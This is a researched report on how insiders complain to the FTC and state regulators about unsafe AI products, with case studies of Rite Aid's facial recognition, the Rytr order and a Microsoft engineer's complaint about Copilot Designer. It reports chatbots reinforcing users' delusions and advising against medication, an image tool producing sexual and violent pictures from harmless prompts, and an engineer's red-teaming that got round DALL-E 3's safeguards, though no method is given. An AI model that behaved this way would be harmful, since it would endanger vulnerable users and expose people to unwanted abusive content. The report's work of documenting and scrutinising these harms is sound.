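# Insider complaints to consumer-protection regulators about unsafe AI models

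## How an insider's complaint reaches a consumer-protection agency

Consumer-protection agencies enforce laws against misleading and harmful business practices. The main federal one in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose work covers robocalls, car dealers and, more recently, chatbots and image generators. Most people who complain to it about an AI product are customers, but occasionally the complaint comes from someone who works for the company that makes the product. An insider complaint is a report to a government agency by a current or former employee or contractor about their own company's conduct or product. Complaints from customers, competitors or campaign groups with no inside access are called outsider complaints.

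### Defects and who can see them

Insider complaints about AI are usually about a model safety defect, meaning a repeatable behaviour of an AI model or product that can harm people and that its maker has not fixed or disclosed. In March 2025 a woman in Utah told the FTC that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had advised her son not to take his prescribed medication and told him that his parents were dangerous while he was going through a delusional breakdown. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reproduces several complaints, including hers, that the outlet obtained under the Freedom of Information Act but could not verify.

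One bad reply becomes a defect if the model tends to answer people in that state that way and the company neither fixes nor discloses the problem. There is some reason to suspect such a tendency. A user in Washington State complained that ChatGPT had spent much of a 57-minute session assuring them that they were not hallucinating, then reversed itself. A document on the Iowa Attorney General's website lists incidents that include poisonings and hospitalizations for psychosis. In many of them, according to the document, AI products encouraged users' delusions or assured users that they were not delusional.

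The mother in Utah could see only one conversation, and she could not find a phone number for the company. An employee on the right team may be able to see how often the behaviour occurs, whether tests showed it before release, and who decided to release the product anyway. Outsiders can rarely learn any of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and says the public lacks information on subjects including safety practices, pre-deployment testing and downstream impacts. It recommends whistleblower protections partly because employees can disclose more than developers choose to publish.

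Regulators depend heavily on victims coming forward, but few do. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to a congressional committee, cites research in which only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The share could well be lower for chatbot harms, since people whose delusions were reinforced by a chatbot may not know that anything went wrong.

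Employees can be mistaken too. An engineer who finds a fault by testing a product after hours may not know that another team is already working on the fault, or that the company has weighed the risk and has an answer to it.

### Three routes

An employee who finds a defect can raise it internally, complain to a regulator or leak it to the press. Internal escalation, through managers, reporting systems, safety teams or the board, reaches the people who can change the model, but they are free to do nothing. An insider complaint reaches officials who cannot change the model themselves but can, if they choose, compel the company to produce documents and answer questions. A press leak, in which the employee passes internal information or documents to journalists, cannot compel the company to act, but it can alert customers, investors and legislators within days.

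Most cases use more than one of these routes. An employee may spend months raising a concern with managers, then write to the FTC and give the letter to a reporter on the same day. This is sensible for the employee, but it makes the complaint's effect hard to isolate. The routes also differ in their legal protection against retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other punishment for reporting a problem).

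### The agencies

According to the *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the FTC is the only federal agency legally required both to protect consumers and to promote competition across most of the economy. Its Bureau of Consumer Protection enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices. Section 5 has no special category for faulty AI models, so a complaint about one has to describe an unfair or deceptive act or practice.

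State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, enforce state consumer laws and can sue alone or alongside the FTC. Maryland's attorney general joined the FTC in a case against a car-dealership group that ended in a joint order in April 2026. Agencies abroad, such as Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission and Canada's Competition Bureau, do comparable work. Canada's bureau and more than 20 American states pass complaints to the FTC's database, and the FTC shares reports with law enforcement at home and overseas. Several agencies may therefore read a complaint that an employee sends to only one.

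### What happens to a complaint

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023) lets anyone begin informally by complaining to the FTC through a website, by telephone, or in a signed statement to the Office of the Secretary that describes the alleged violation and any supporting evidence. The rule makes no separate provision for employees. The FTC can create a separate channel for a particular kind of complaint. In April 2026, it was preparing a site solely for complaints about platforms that fail to take down nonconsensual sexual images as a new law requires.

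Where an employee sends a complaint may affect how the agency handles it. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Operating Manual*, whose chapter on correspondence dates from 1989 and 1997, describes a central section that opened mail addressed to the agency in general, answered what it could with standard paragraphs and forwarded the rest. The Office of the Secretary logged letters from Congress and sent them to the responsible bureau. The details have surely changed since then, but the manual suggests why an employee might ask a senator to forward a letter rather than fill in the web form.

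Reports from the public go into the Consumer Sentinel Network, a database open to FTC staff and more than 2,000 other American law enforcers. Investigators, lawyers and analysts read the reports to spot patterns and build cases, according to Military Consumer, a government site for service members. Reading a report does not oblige them to act on it. Only the commissioners and a few senior officials can authorize a consumer-protection investigation, so a complainant has to persuade one of them, either directly or through someone else.

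In a post about data-security cases, a neighbouring field, the FTC explained that staff typically begin by reviewing public material or contacting the company, and sometimes stop there. If they go on, they may ask for audits, risk assessments and training materials, and interview people who know the practices in question. An insider's letter is probably most useful at this stage, because investigators can learn from it which documents exist and whom to ask. To compel documents, answers or testimony in a case about unfair or deceptive practices, staff use a civil investigative demand, which the press often calls a subpoena. The commissioners must first pass a resolution authorising it.

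All of this normally happens out of public view. When it slightly loosened its policy, the FTC (1998) explained that it generally keeps the existence and targets of an investigation confidential until it issues or files a complaint of its own, announces a proposed settlement or closes the matter. Staff may say a little more if the company has disclosed the investigation in a press release or a government filing. They may also speak in general terms about a heavily publicized practice, without naming a company that has not named itself. One reason for the secrecy is fairness to the company, since an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. Under the manual, staff who had to reveal an investigation to a witness were to stress that they had drawn no conclusions.

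A complainant does not become a party to any proceeding that results, and usually learns little about it. Juliana Henderson, an FTC spokesperson, told FedScoop for its article *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* that the agency does not respond to each complaint and uses them "to help target our investigatory resources". Under the old manual, staff could tell a complainant that the practice was of concern and that the information would go into the files. They could not say that an unannounced investigation was under way, and the letters announcing its end went to the company and other parties of interest. A complainant who hears nothing can therefore infer almost nothing, since the complaint may be sitting unread or may have led the FTC to send the company a long list of demands. In the second case the company would know about the investigation, because the FTC must tell anyone from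 whom it seeks documents or information the investigation's purpose and scope.

FTC policy is not to publish or divulge a complainant's name, with exceptions. Staff may disclose the identity of a consumer or consumer representative who complained about a specific product, either when referring the complaint elsewhere or to advance an investigation. The wording leaves it unclear whether that covers an engineer who writes about her own employer's chatbot. The contents of her letter may be more likely to reveal her identity to the company than any disclosure by the FTC, since only a few colleagues may have seen the test results it describes.

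The FTC does not have to act on a complaint. By rule it acts only in the public interest and stays out of merely private disputes. The US Supreme Court made public interest a condition of the agency's power in 1929, in a case about a Washington window-shade seller trading as "The Shade Shop". The Court held that where the facts show no public interest, the agency should drop the case, and a court should dismiss any suit to enforce the agency's order. A defect in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would easily meet that condition. Priorities and money are the harder obstacle. The manual allowed staff to tell a complainant that action was unlikely because of limited resources or "established priorities", even where the conduct might well break the law.

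### The released complaints about ChatGPT

Two public-records releases give a fair idea of the other complaints an agency receives alongside an insider's letter. Gizmodo obtained 93 complaints about ChatGPT from roughly a year, and FedScoop obtained about 200 covering OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic. All the legible ones appear to come from outsiders.

Much of the material in FedScoop's file concerns money. People could not cancel subscriptions, or paid for "unlimited" plans and then ran into limits. A large share of the xAI entries concern scams unrelated to the company's models. People bought fake cryptocurrency tokens that used xAI's name, and in one case from Colorado, someone wrote cashier's checks for $50,000 and $150,000 after befriending a person they took for Elon Musk. At least four letters protesting OpenAI's removal of an older model, GPT-4o, share a title and most of their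 text, and one still contains the unfilled placeholder "(Country)".

Some of these complaints describe possible safety defects. One parent wrote that, in a conversation after their son's funeral, ChatGPT said it had made a joke about sexually assaulting a child. Several people reported that minors could access a sexualised character in xAI's Grok app. Two of them used identical wording and added that the character was explicit even in the app's "kid mode". Gizmodo's set includes complaints blaming ChatGPT's instructions for a puppy's illness and for burned skin.

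Some customers' complaints would make a real insider's harder to recognise, because they mention "retaliation", internal logs and confessions by the company. The confession is often something the chatbot said. One complainant reported that three versions of ChatGPT had "independently confirmed" the theft of his ideas. Another had nearly 5,000 screenshots and an admission from the model that a monitoring team was experimenting on him. A chatbot's statements about its maker's conduct are generated text and prove very little, but anyone reading the complaints has to tell them apart from an engineer's account of an actual test. None of the complainants in the legible entries identify themselves as employees, but the FTC withheld more than a dozen entries entirely, and an employee could have written one of those.

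Two hundred complaints is also a tiny number by the database's standards. The FTC reported that Sentinel took in 6.5 million reports of all kinds in 2024, or about 200 every 15 minutes. Consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025, and the agency brought 40 actions over fraud and related practices that fiscal year. Many of its fraud cases start from Sentinel data or draw on it. But a system of this kind is best suited to finding patterns, such as thousands of reports about the same fake bank. An insider's letter may be the only one of its kind, and its value is in the attached evidence, which someone has to read.

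### Questions for comparing cases

Most of what an agency does with a complaint is hidden, so the best place to look for an effect is the product. One can ask what changed in the product after the complaint, how soon and how deeply, and what other pressure the company was under at the time.

An example from FedScoop's file shows why all four are needed. According to one complainant, OpenAI added an option in late July 2025 that let search engines index conversations users had shared by link, then removed it on August 1 after a public backlash. The change was real and took days, but it was partial, since users still could not revoke all their shared links at once. The complaint to the FTC cannot have caused it, because the complainant wrote after OpenAI had removed the option.

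How deep a fix goes needs particular care with AI models. Suppose OpenAI had answered the mother in Utah by blocking messages that mention medication. That would be a prompt filter, which refuses certain requests but leaves the underlying model unchanged, so a user who phrased things differently could get the same bad advice. Retraining the model to stop going along with delusions would go deeper and probably take longer. A company can also change the warning label or the age rating, which may correct a deception without making the product safer.

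The hardest question to settle is usually whether other pressure led to the fix. A fix made a week after a complaint may have been in preparation for months, or may be a response to a newspaper story, a lawsuit, a senator's letter, or a civil investigative demand that only the company and the FTC know about. The evidence that the complaint led to the fix is strongest when the company changed the exact behaviour the employee described, soon after learning of the complaint, and under little other pressure.

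## Rite Aid's facial recognition and the FTC's power over faulty models

In December 2023 the FTC accused Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, of running a facial recognition system that kept mistaking innocent customers for shoplifters. The case shows in unusual detail how the agency applies Section 5 to an AI model that makes harmful mistakes. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, but settled without a trial, so no court tested them.

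### How the system failed

Rite Aid used facial recognition from October 2012 to July 2020 in hundreds of stores, most of them in and around large cities. The FTC (2023) alleged in its court filing that security staff had built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of suspected wrongdoers, and had been told to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Many of the pictures were poor stills from security cameras or snapshots from employees' phones.

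Cameras photographed customers as they entered or walked around. Software from two outside vendors compared each face with the watchlist and calculated a confidence score for how likely the two pictures were to show the same person. If the score passed a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with the vendors, employees received an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a near-certain match from one that barely passed the threshold.

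The locations of the alerts revealed many of the mistakes. Over five days, a single watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts at over 130 stores across the country. A picture that staff in the Bronx added in May 2020 had set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Distance alone proves little because shoplifters can travel, but the FTC also found more than 2,000 alerts that followed a distant alert for the same entry so quickly that one person could hardly have caused both.

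The true error rate of Rite Aid's facial recognition is unknown. Its later software let employees record whether a match was correct, and company policy required them to, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they failed to do so for about two-thirds of alerts. They still recorded thousands of false matches.

The errors probably fell hardest on women and on Black and Asian customers. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts in mostly Black or Asian areas and alerts for people with typically feminine names were more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring matches were more often wrong. This is an inference from the scores, because Rite Aid had never tested whether accuracy varied by race or sex. In one case, employees called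 the police about a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

People inside Rite Aid knew a good deal about the problems with its facial recognition system. An executive told a vendor that one picture, uploaded that day with an instruction to contact the police, had caused "dozens of false alerts". An employee told the vendor that most of the pictures from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate. Both vendors disclaimed the accuracy of their products, and Rite Aid asked neither for test results. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". Quite a few employees could have told the FTC about these facts, which a customer thrown out of a store in Philadelphia had no way of knowing.

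### The press and the settlement

Some people with inside knowledge did talk, but to reporters. In July 2020 Reuters published an investigation that, according to a report carried by IPS News, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than 40 sources familiar with the systems. Gizmodo recounted that the reporters also visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles and found facial recognition in 33, and that stores in poorer areas were much more likely to have it.

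Rite Aid turned the system off. The FTC alleged that it did so only after learning that press coverage was imminent, and Meyer (2023), in *Rite Aid ‘left its customers facing humiliation,’ says FTC*, also credits Reuters with prompting the shutdown. The company told Reuters that the decision was partly a response to a wider debate in the industry. That may be true, because several large technology companies had stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to the police the month before. Still, the timing points strongly to the press. Complaints from customers and reports of bad matches from staff had not ended the programme.

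Rite Aid shut down the system voluntarily more than three years before the FTC sued, but the lawsuit made the stop binding. Under the settlement, which the commissioners approved 3–0, Rite Aid could not use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same, according to the FTC. The agency has not disclosed what prompted its inquiry, and its filing does not mention an employee who wrote to it.

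The order also covered future systems. Before using any automated biometric security system, Rite Aid would need solid proof that it was accurate, and would have to shut it down if errors contributed to a risk of harm, according to the FTC's guidance for businesses. The company would also have to tell people in writing when it added them to a watchlist or acted against them because of a match. A federal judge entered the order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC's *Decision* revising an earlier order against the company. Rite Aid, which was already in bankruptcy when the FTC sued, closed its last stores in October 2025.

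### When a faulty model is unfair

Congress defined unfair practices in 1994, in 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, the injury must not be reasonably avoidable by them, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The FTC has to establish all three, but it does not have to show that the company intended harm.

The alleged injuries at Rite Aid ranged from embarrassment to danger. The FTC said employees followed people around the store, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or colleagues, called the police, and sent people away without prescribed medicines. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, substantial injury usually means harm to money, health or safety, and emotional distress is not ordinarily enough. The case would therefore have been weaker if it had rested on humiliation alone,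 without the missed medication and the calls to the police. The FTC described no wrongful arrest, but it could count the risk of one because the legal test also covers practices "likely to cause" substantial injury.

Customers could not avoid the facial recognition system because Rite Aid did not tell them about it and instructed employees not to reveal it to customers or the media. Even someone who had heard about the system could not have removed a stranger's blurry picture from the watchlist.

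The FTC gave the system's benefits the least attention, dismissing them in one sentence. Catching thieves is a real benefit, since lower losses can keep prices down and stores open. But Rite Aid had never measured how often its alerts were right, so it would have struggled to show what the system achieved. The FTC also did not need to prove that facial recognition does more harm than good, because it charged Rite Aid with using the technology "without taking reasonable steps" to address the risks. Testing the software before launch and deleting a picture after its first hundred false alerts would have cost little and kept most of the benefit.

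A case about a chatbot would probably have to be framed the same way. Suppose ChatGPT tended to advise delusional users against taking their medication, as the woman in Utah said it had advised her son. The danger to health would clearly be substantial. A user in that state could hardly recognize the advice as bad, although OpenAI would point to its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. But hundreds of millions of people find the product useful, and the FTC would probably lose if it had to show that ChatGPT as a whole does more harm than good. It would do better to identify a specific precaution the company had left out, such as a test for conversations of this kind or a fix that engineers had already proposed. Often only an insider can tell the agency that such a fix existed.

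### When a faulty model makes a company's claims deceptive

The test for deception concerns what the company told people. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) draws the test's three parts from court decisions. There must be a representation, omission or practice; it must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances; and it must be material, meaning it matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to show that any particular customer was misled. Ferguson became the agency's chairman in 2025.

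The FTC had already used this test against Rite Aid in 2010, after news reports that its pharmacies were throwing papers with customers' personal details into open dumpsters. Rite Aid had claimed to take reasonable measures to protect such information. The FTC alleged that this claim was misleading because the company had not taken those measures. The claim was material because people care who can read their prescriptions.

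In 2023 the FTC did not charge Rite Aid with deception over its facial recognition. It alleged that the company had failed to tell customers about the technology, but not that it had made false statements about it. An omission can deceive when it turns something the company has said into a half-truth, but the FTC generally treats complete silence as a question of unfairness. In the leading example, a 1984 case, International Harvester sold petrol tractors that could spray hot fuel when the driver opened the tank, and did not adequately warn the farmers who owned them. The FTC held that this was unfair but not deceptive. A company that discovers a dangerous behaviour in its model and says nothing is in much the same position.

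Many AI companies, however, publish safety claims and age ratings, and an insider's test results may show that these are false. The FTC can then charge the company with deception, which is the easier charge to prove because the agency does not have to weigh the product's benefits. In 2024 it charged DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI "robot lawyer", with deceiving customers about what the service could do, and Ferguson supported the case. But a company may be able to cure the deception by changing the label or age rating, without fixing the model.

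### From a demand for documents to a fine

If a complaint persuades the FTC to look further, the agency can use a civil investigative demand to obtain documents that the complainant could only describe. The company can ask the commissioners to narrow or withdraw the demand. If it still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Gaps in the company's response can also become evidence. In December 2022 the FTC demanded records showing how Rite Aid had checked its suppliers' data security, and it later alleged that Rite Aid had never provided hundreds of contracts and assessments.

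A 6(b) order also compels answers, but the agency uses it to study an industry and doesn't need to suspect the recipient of wrongdoing. It would suit a defect that many companies' models share, but it is slow. In December 2020 the agency began a study of nine social media and video services, including YouTube and TikTok, and it released the report almost four years later, as Ferguson (2024) noted in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. A chatbot company might replace its model several times in that period.

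The commissioners formally accuse a company by voting to issue their own complaint, for which they need reason to believe that the company has broken the law. They can bring the case before one of the agency's administrative judges or ask a federal court for an injunction. The law allows them to go to court only when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules. In 2019, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania threw out an FTC case about conduct that the drug company Shire ViroPharma had ended years earlier.

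The FTC sued Rite Aid in Pennsylvania more than three years after the company turned off its facial recognition cameras. That delay is probably why the FTC listed reasons to expect the company to start again, including that it had stopped only because press coverage was imminent. Similarly, if a company quietly fixes a defect soon after an employee's letter, customers are safer, but the FTC may have trouble getting a court order to prevent a repeat. The FTC can still bring an administrative case over past conduct.

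Most companies settle, usually through a consent order in which they accept duties, normally without admitting the alleged violations. The FTC then publishes the proposed order, takes comments for 30 days, and decides whether to make it final. The Federal Register (2024) describes this procedure for Rytr, an AI company. Most of the duties in Rytr's order were to last 20 years. Rite Aid's settlement combined a court injunction with a revised version of its 2010 consent order.

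An order can also require a company to destroy a model. The standard example is Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but most users had it on by default and could not turn it off. The FTC also alleged that the company kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had used images from users' photos to develop facial recognition technology, which it also sold to businesses. Under the 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photos and videos of deactivated accounts, the facial data it had collected without consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

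The reasoning was that deleting the photos alone would have let the company keep what it had gained from them, because a trained model retains the useful patterns in its data. Deleting the model is therefore a good remedy when a company took the data improperly. It is less suited to a chatbot that learned from lawfully obtained text and gives dangerous advice. Destroying the chatbot's model would remove the defect along with everything useful, so a judge or commissioner would probably prefer to require the company to test and repair it.

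A company that breaks an FTC order, or knowingly breaks one of the agency's formal rules, can face civil penalties for each violation. Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (2025) gives the maximum under the rule against fake reviews as $53,088 per violation. Penalties could add up quickly for a product with millions of users, but the FTC does not always seek them. It alleged that Rite Aid had violated the 2010 order since at least 2017, charged the violation as a further unfair practice, and requested an injunction without specifying a sum of money.

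### The limits of Section 5

A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time generally pays no fine, however serious the harm. Unless the company has also broken a formal rule or another law that provides for penalties, the FTC can usually win only an order, and must wait for the company to breach it before seeking a fine. This makes an insider complaint less of a threat to a new AI company, though the same complaint can matter much more if the employer is already under an order.

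In 2021 it became harder for the FTC to get money back for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lender, the Supreme Court overturned an award of about $1.27 billion. The FTC had long won refunds under a provision that lets courts issue permanent injunctions, because lower courts had read it to include them. The justices unanimously held that the provision authorises orders about conduct, not awards of money. The FTC can still seek refunds when a company has broken a formal rule. Otherwise it must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Releasing a model with a known fault, in the hope of repairing it later, might not meet that standard. People harmed by a chatbot may also have lost little money for the FTC to recover.

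The FTC has no general power to approve products before release. Rite Aid needed no permission to install its cameras and used them for nearly eight years. An employee who warns the agency a week before a launch is therefore asking it to investigate and perhaps go to court, whereas an agency that issues permits can simply suspend one.

Free speech is another obstacle when the harm comes from what a model writes or draws. Ferguson argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over tools that help people speak, and that a broad enough legal theory would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because someone might use it to write a fake review. The argument is weak against a deception charge, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading claims about a product. It is also less persuasive when no person chose the words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit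 over a teenager's suicide declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was protected speech.

Companies might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, such as comments on a website. A chatbot's maker would have to argue that a reply its own model composed was another person's information. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said they do not think it covers generative AI. The defence would be stronger if the model had repeated a web page almost word for word or a user had supplied the harmful content. This defence would not have helped Rite Aid, because the FTC objected to how the company ran the system and treated its customers.

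### Rytr and the argument over how far unfairness reaches

The FTC extended its use of Section 5 in September 2024 with a case against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant. The product could draft more than 40 kinds of text, including emails, song lyrics and, from April 2021, customer reviews. A user could enter little more than a product's name and receive a review with specific details the user hadn't supplied. According to the FTC, one subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in one month, and another generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving services.

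The agency charged Rytr with giving users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, and with an unfair practice for offering the tool at all. Rytr, which had already withdrawn the feature, agreed to a consent order that banned it from selling any service for generating reviews. The commissioners approved the order 3-2, with Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voting against it.

Supporters of the order thought the harm was obvious. Truth in Advertising (2024), a campaign group, rejected the objection that the harm was only theoretical, because a review full of invented details would almost certainly be false for whoever posted it. Consumer Reports (2024) also argued that the injury was foreseeable because people rely so much on online reviews. In a reply to one commenter, the FTC stressed that the tool was designed to produce thousands of convincing reviews from almost no input. It is hard to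 see an honest use for output on that scale, such as the 39,200 reviews of imitation handbags.

The dissenters replied that the FTC had not identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that unfairness "requires proof—not speculation—of harm", and that the majority had treated drafts as finished reviews. She thought it had also ignored the benefits of drafts. For example, a dog owner reading a draft review of a shampoo might remember that the dog had been shedding more, correct the draft and post a more useful review. She also objected to making law through settlements, because a company may accept a legal theory that a court would reject, and other companies then change their behaviour to match.

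Ferguson's main objection was that the seller of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law, since pencils and printers can also produce false reviews. He cited a clockmaker that had licensed its famous trademark to another firm, knew that the firm was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing. Lekas, writing for a software industry association, said the case was apparently the first to apply the means-and-instrumentalities theory to a product that was neither inherently deceptive nor useful only for breaking the law.

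On the evidence the FTC presented, the dissenters had the stronger argument against banning the whole feature. But the usage records suggest a narrower case was possible. Someone at Rytr could have looked at the handbag account and drawn the obvious conclusion, but the FTC never alleged that anyone had. An employee with an internal message about that account might have supplied proof that someone did.

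After the change of administration, the dissenters' view prevailed. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency cancelled the Rytr order on 22 December. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the plan. Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only commissioners taking part, both voted for it.

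The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two reasons for the decision: the facts alleged in 2024 did not amount to a violation of Section 5, and an order with no violation behind it burdened a young industry without protecting anyone. In the *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called the decision "a green light for scammers". That overstates it a little, because in the same month the agency was sending warning letters about suspected breaches of its rule against fake reviews, though it no longer wanted to hold Rytr, the toolmaker, responsible for them.

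The withdrawal makes some insider complaints harder to turn into a case. An employee who reports that customers could misuse a model now has to show much more, ideally that someone is misusing it and that the company knows. The same objection is much weaker when the product itself does the harm. Rite Aid's system sent employees after innocent people without anyone setting out to deceive, and a chatbot can likewise talk a patient out of taking medication without a dishonest user. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer told the FTC that Copilot Designer answered harmless requests with violent or sexual pictures, a complaint that resembles the Rite Aid case more than the Rytr case. The FTC would still have to show that such pictures cause substantial injury, which is harder than showing that an 11-year-old girl was injured when employees stopped and searched her.

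## Microsoft's Copilot Designer and the 2024 letter to the FTC

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead who had worked at Microsoft for more than six years, complained to the FTC about Copilot Designer. The tool, formerly called Bing Image Creator, generated pictures from typed descriptions, called prompts. It ran on DALL-E 3, a model built by OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a major investor. Jones did not work on the tool, but he tested it in his spare time by red teaming, which means trying to make a product misbehave to find its faults.

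Most of the public evidence comes from Jones, and both companies disputed part of his account. He attached his earlier letters to *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), his letter to Microsoft's board.

### Reports inside Microsoft

On 1 December 2023, Jones told his managers that he had found a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards against harmful pictures. They told him to enter it in Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The person handling the report replied the same day that they were closing the case. They explained that the team watched Microsoft's network and accounts for cyber threats, that this report did not seem to affect either, and that Jones could send feedback through OpenAI's website. GeekWire, a technology news site, later published the reply.

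The answer was fairly reasonable for a security team, since nobody had broken into a system, but it left no one responsible for the fault. OpenAI had trained the model and was probably the only company able to retrain it, while Microsoft ran the product that showed customers the images.

Jones submitted the details on OpenAI's website on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3 until the company had reviewed and probably retrained it. He told his managers about the letter because Microsoft had an observer on that board. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would email its reasons. He deleted it, but by his account he never received the reasons, although he asked for them repeatedly over the next month.

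Jones suspected that the company wanted to avoid bad press. The demand may have had a more innocent motive, since security teams generally prefer to keep a weakness private until it is fixed, and Jones had written that this one was still open. Microsoft did not explain the demand in its statements to GeekWire.

Microsoft also had a channel for concerns about AI, which Jones found little better. The Office of Responsible AI took reports at an email address that forwarded to five employees. Jones told the board that people who wrote to it received no tracking number, that he knew of no deadline for a reply, and that nobody seemed to monitor the address around the clock. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the team that ran it.

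Josh McDuffie, an artist outside the company, had no more success with his complaints. In late December he showed how to make Copilot Designer draw the mutilated heads of well-known politicians. He had been reporting the problem to Microsoft for weeks without an answer, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024).

### The Taylor Swift pictures and the January letter

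In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One stayed up for 17 hours and drew 45 million views, according to Gizmodo. The news site 404 Media traced the pictures to 4chan and to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer, another product that ran on DALL-E 3, to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The White House press secretary told ABC News that the administration was "alarmed by the reports", according to the journalism magazine CJR.

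Microsoft added protections to Designer within days of 404 Media's first story, according to the outlet's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. These included stronger filtering of text prompts (SiliconANGLE, 2024). A spokesperson said the company was still investigating and had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution".

These changes were aimed at deliberate abuse. VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI* pointed out that Microsoft's terms already forbade people to use its services to make nude or pornographic material, so the people making the pictures were breaking the rules. But Jones would later complain mainly about what the product showed to people who had asked for nothing improper.

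On 30 January Jones wrote to Washington State's two senators, Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, to Representative Adam Smith, and to Bob Ferguson, then the state's attorney general (not Andrew Ferguson of the FTC). The copy to the attorney general made this an insider complaint to a consumer-protection regulator, five weeks before the letter to the FTC. Jones argued that the Swift pictures were the kind of abuse he had warned about and that Microsoft had known about the weaknesses. He asked the officials to look into DALL-E 3 and how companies govern such products. He also suggested that the government create a system for reporting and tracking AI risks that employees could use without fear of retaliation.

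Both companies responded publicly to the letter, mainly with denials. Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated and that Jones's techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. OpenAI said much the same about its own systems. Microsoft also said it had recommended that Jones use its internal reporting channels so that it could test his concerns before he went public, and that one of its senior product leaders had passed his feedback to OpenAI. In response, Jones gave GeekWire the text that had closed his Report It Now case.

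Jones does not describe the technique in any of his letters, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. The companies' denial may also have been narrower than it sounded, because a technique can produce disturbing pictures without bypassing a filter if the filter was never set to catch them.

### The internal post and the letters of 6 March

By February, Jones was focusing on a different fault. Copilot Designer sometimes added harmful content to pictures even when the prompt was innocent. When he typed only "car accident", it drew a woman kneeling in front of the car in her underwear, and several women in lingerie sitting on the hood or walking in front of the car. The prompt "pro-choice" also produced lurid pictures, some of which CNBC, a business news channel, later confirmed. *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech* (Higgins, 2024) lists a demon with sharp teeth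 about to eat an infant and a drill-like device labelled "pro choice" being used on a baby.

Another of his examples is more debatable. Given the prompt "teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles", Copilot Designer repeatedly produced photorealistic pictures of children carrying such rifles. The tool did roughly what the user asked, and the complaint was that it should have refused.

OpenAI had itself disclosed part of the problem in October 2023, when it published a system card for DALL-E 3. A system card is a technical report on a model's risks and the steps its maker has taken against them. OpenAI wrote in the card that harmless prompts could occasionally lead an early version of the model to produce suggestive pictures, particularly of women. Jones complained that the same fault persisted in Microsoft's product months later.

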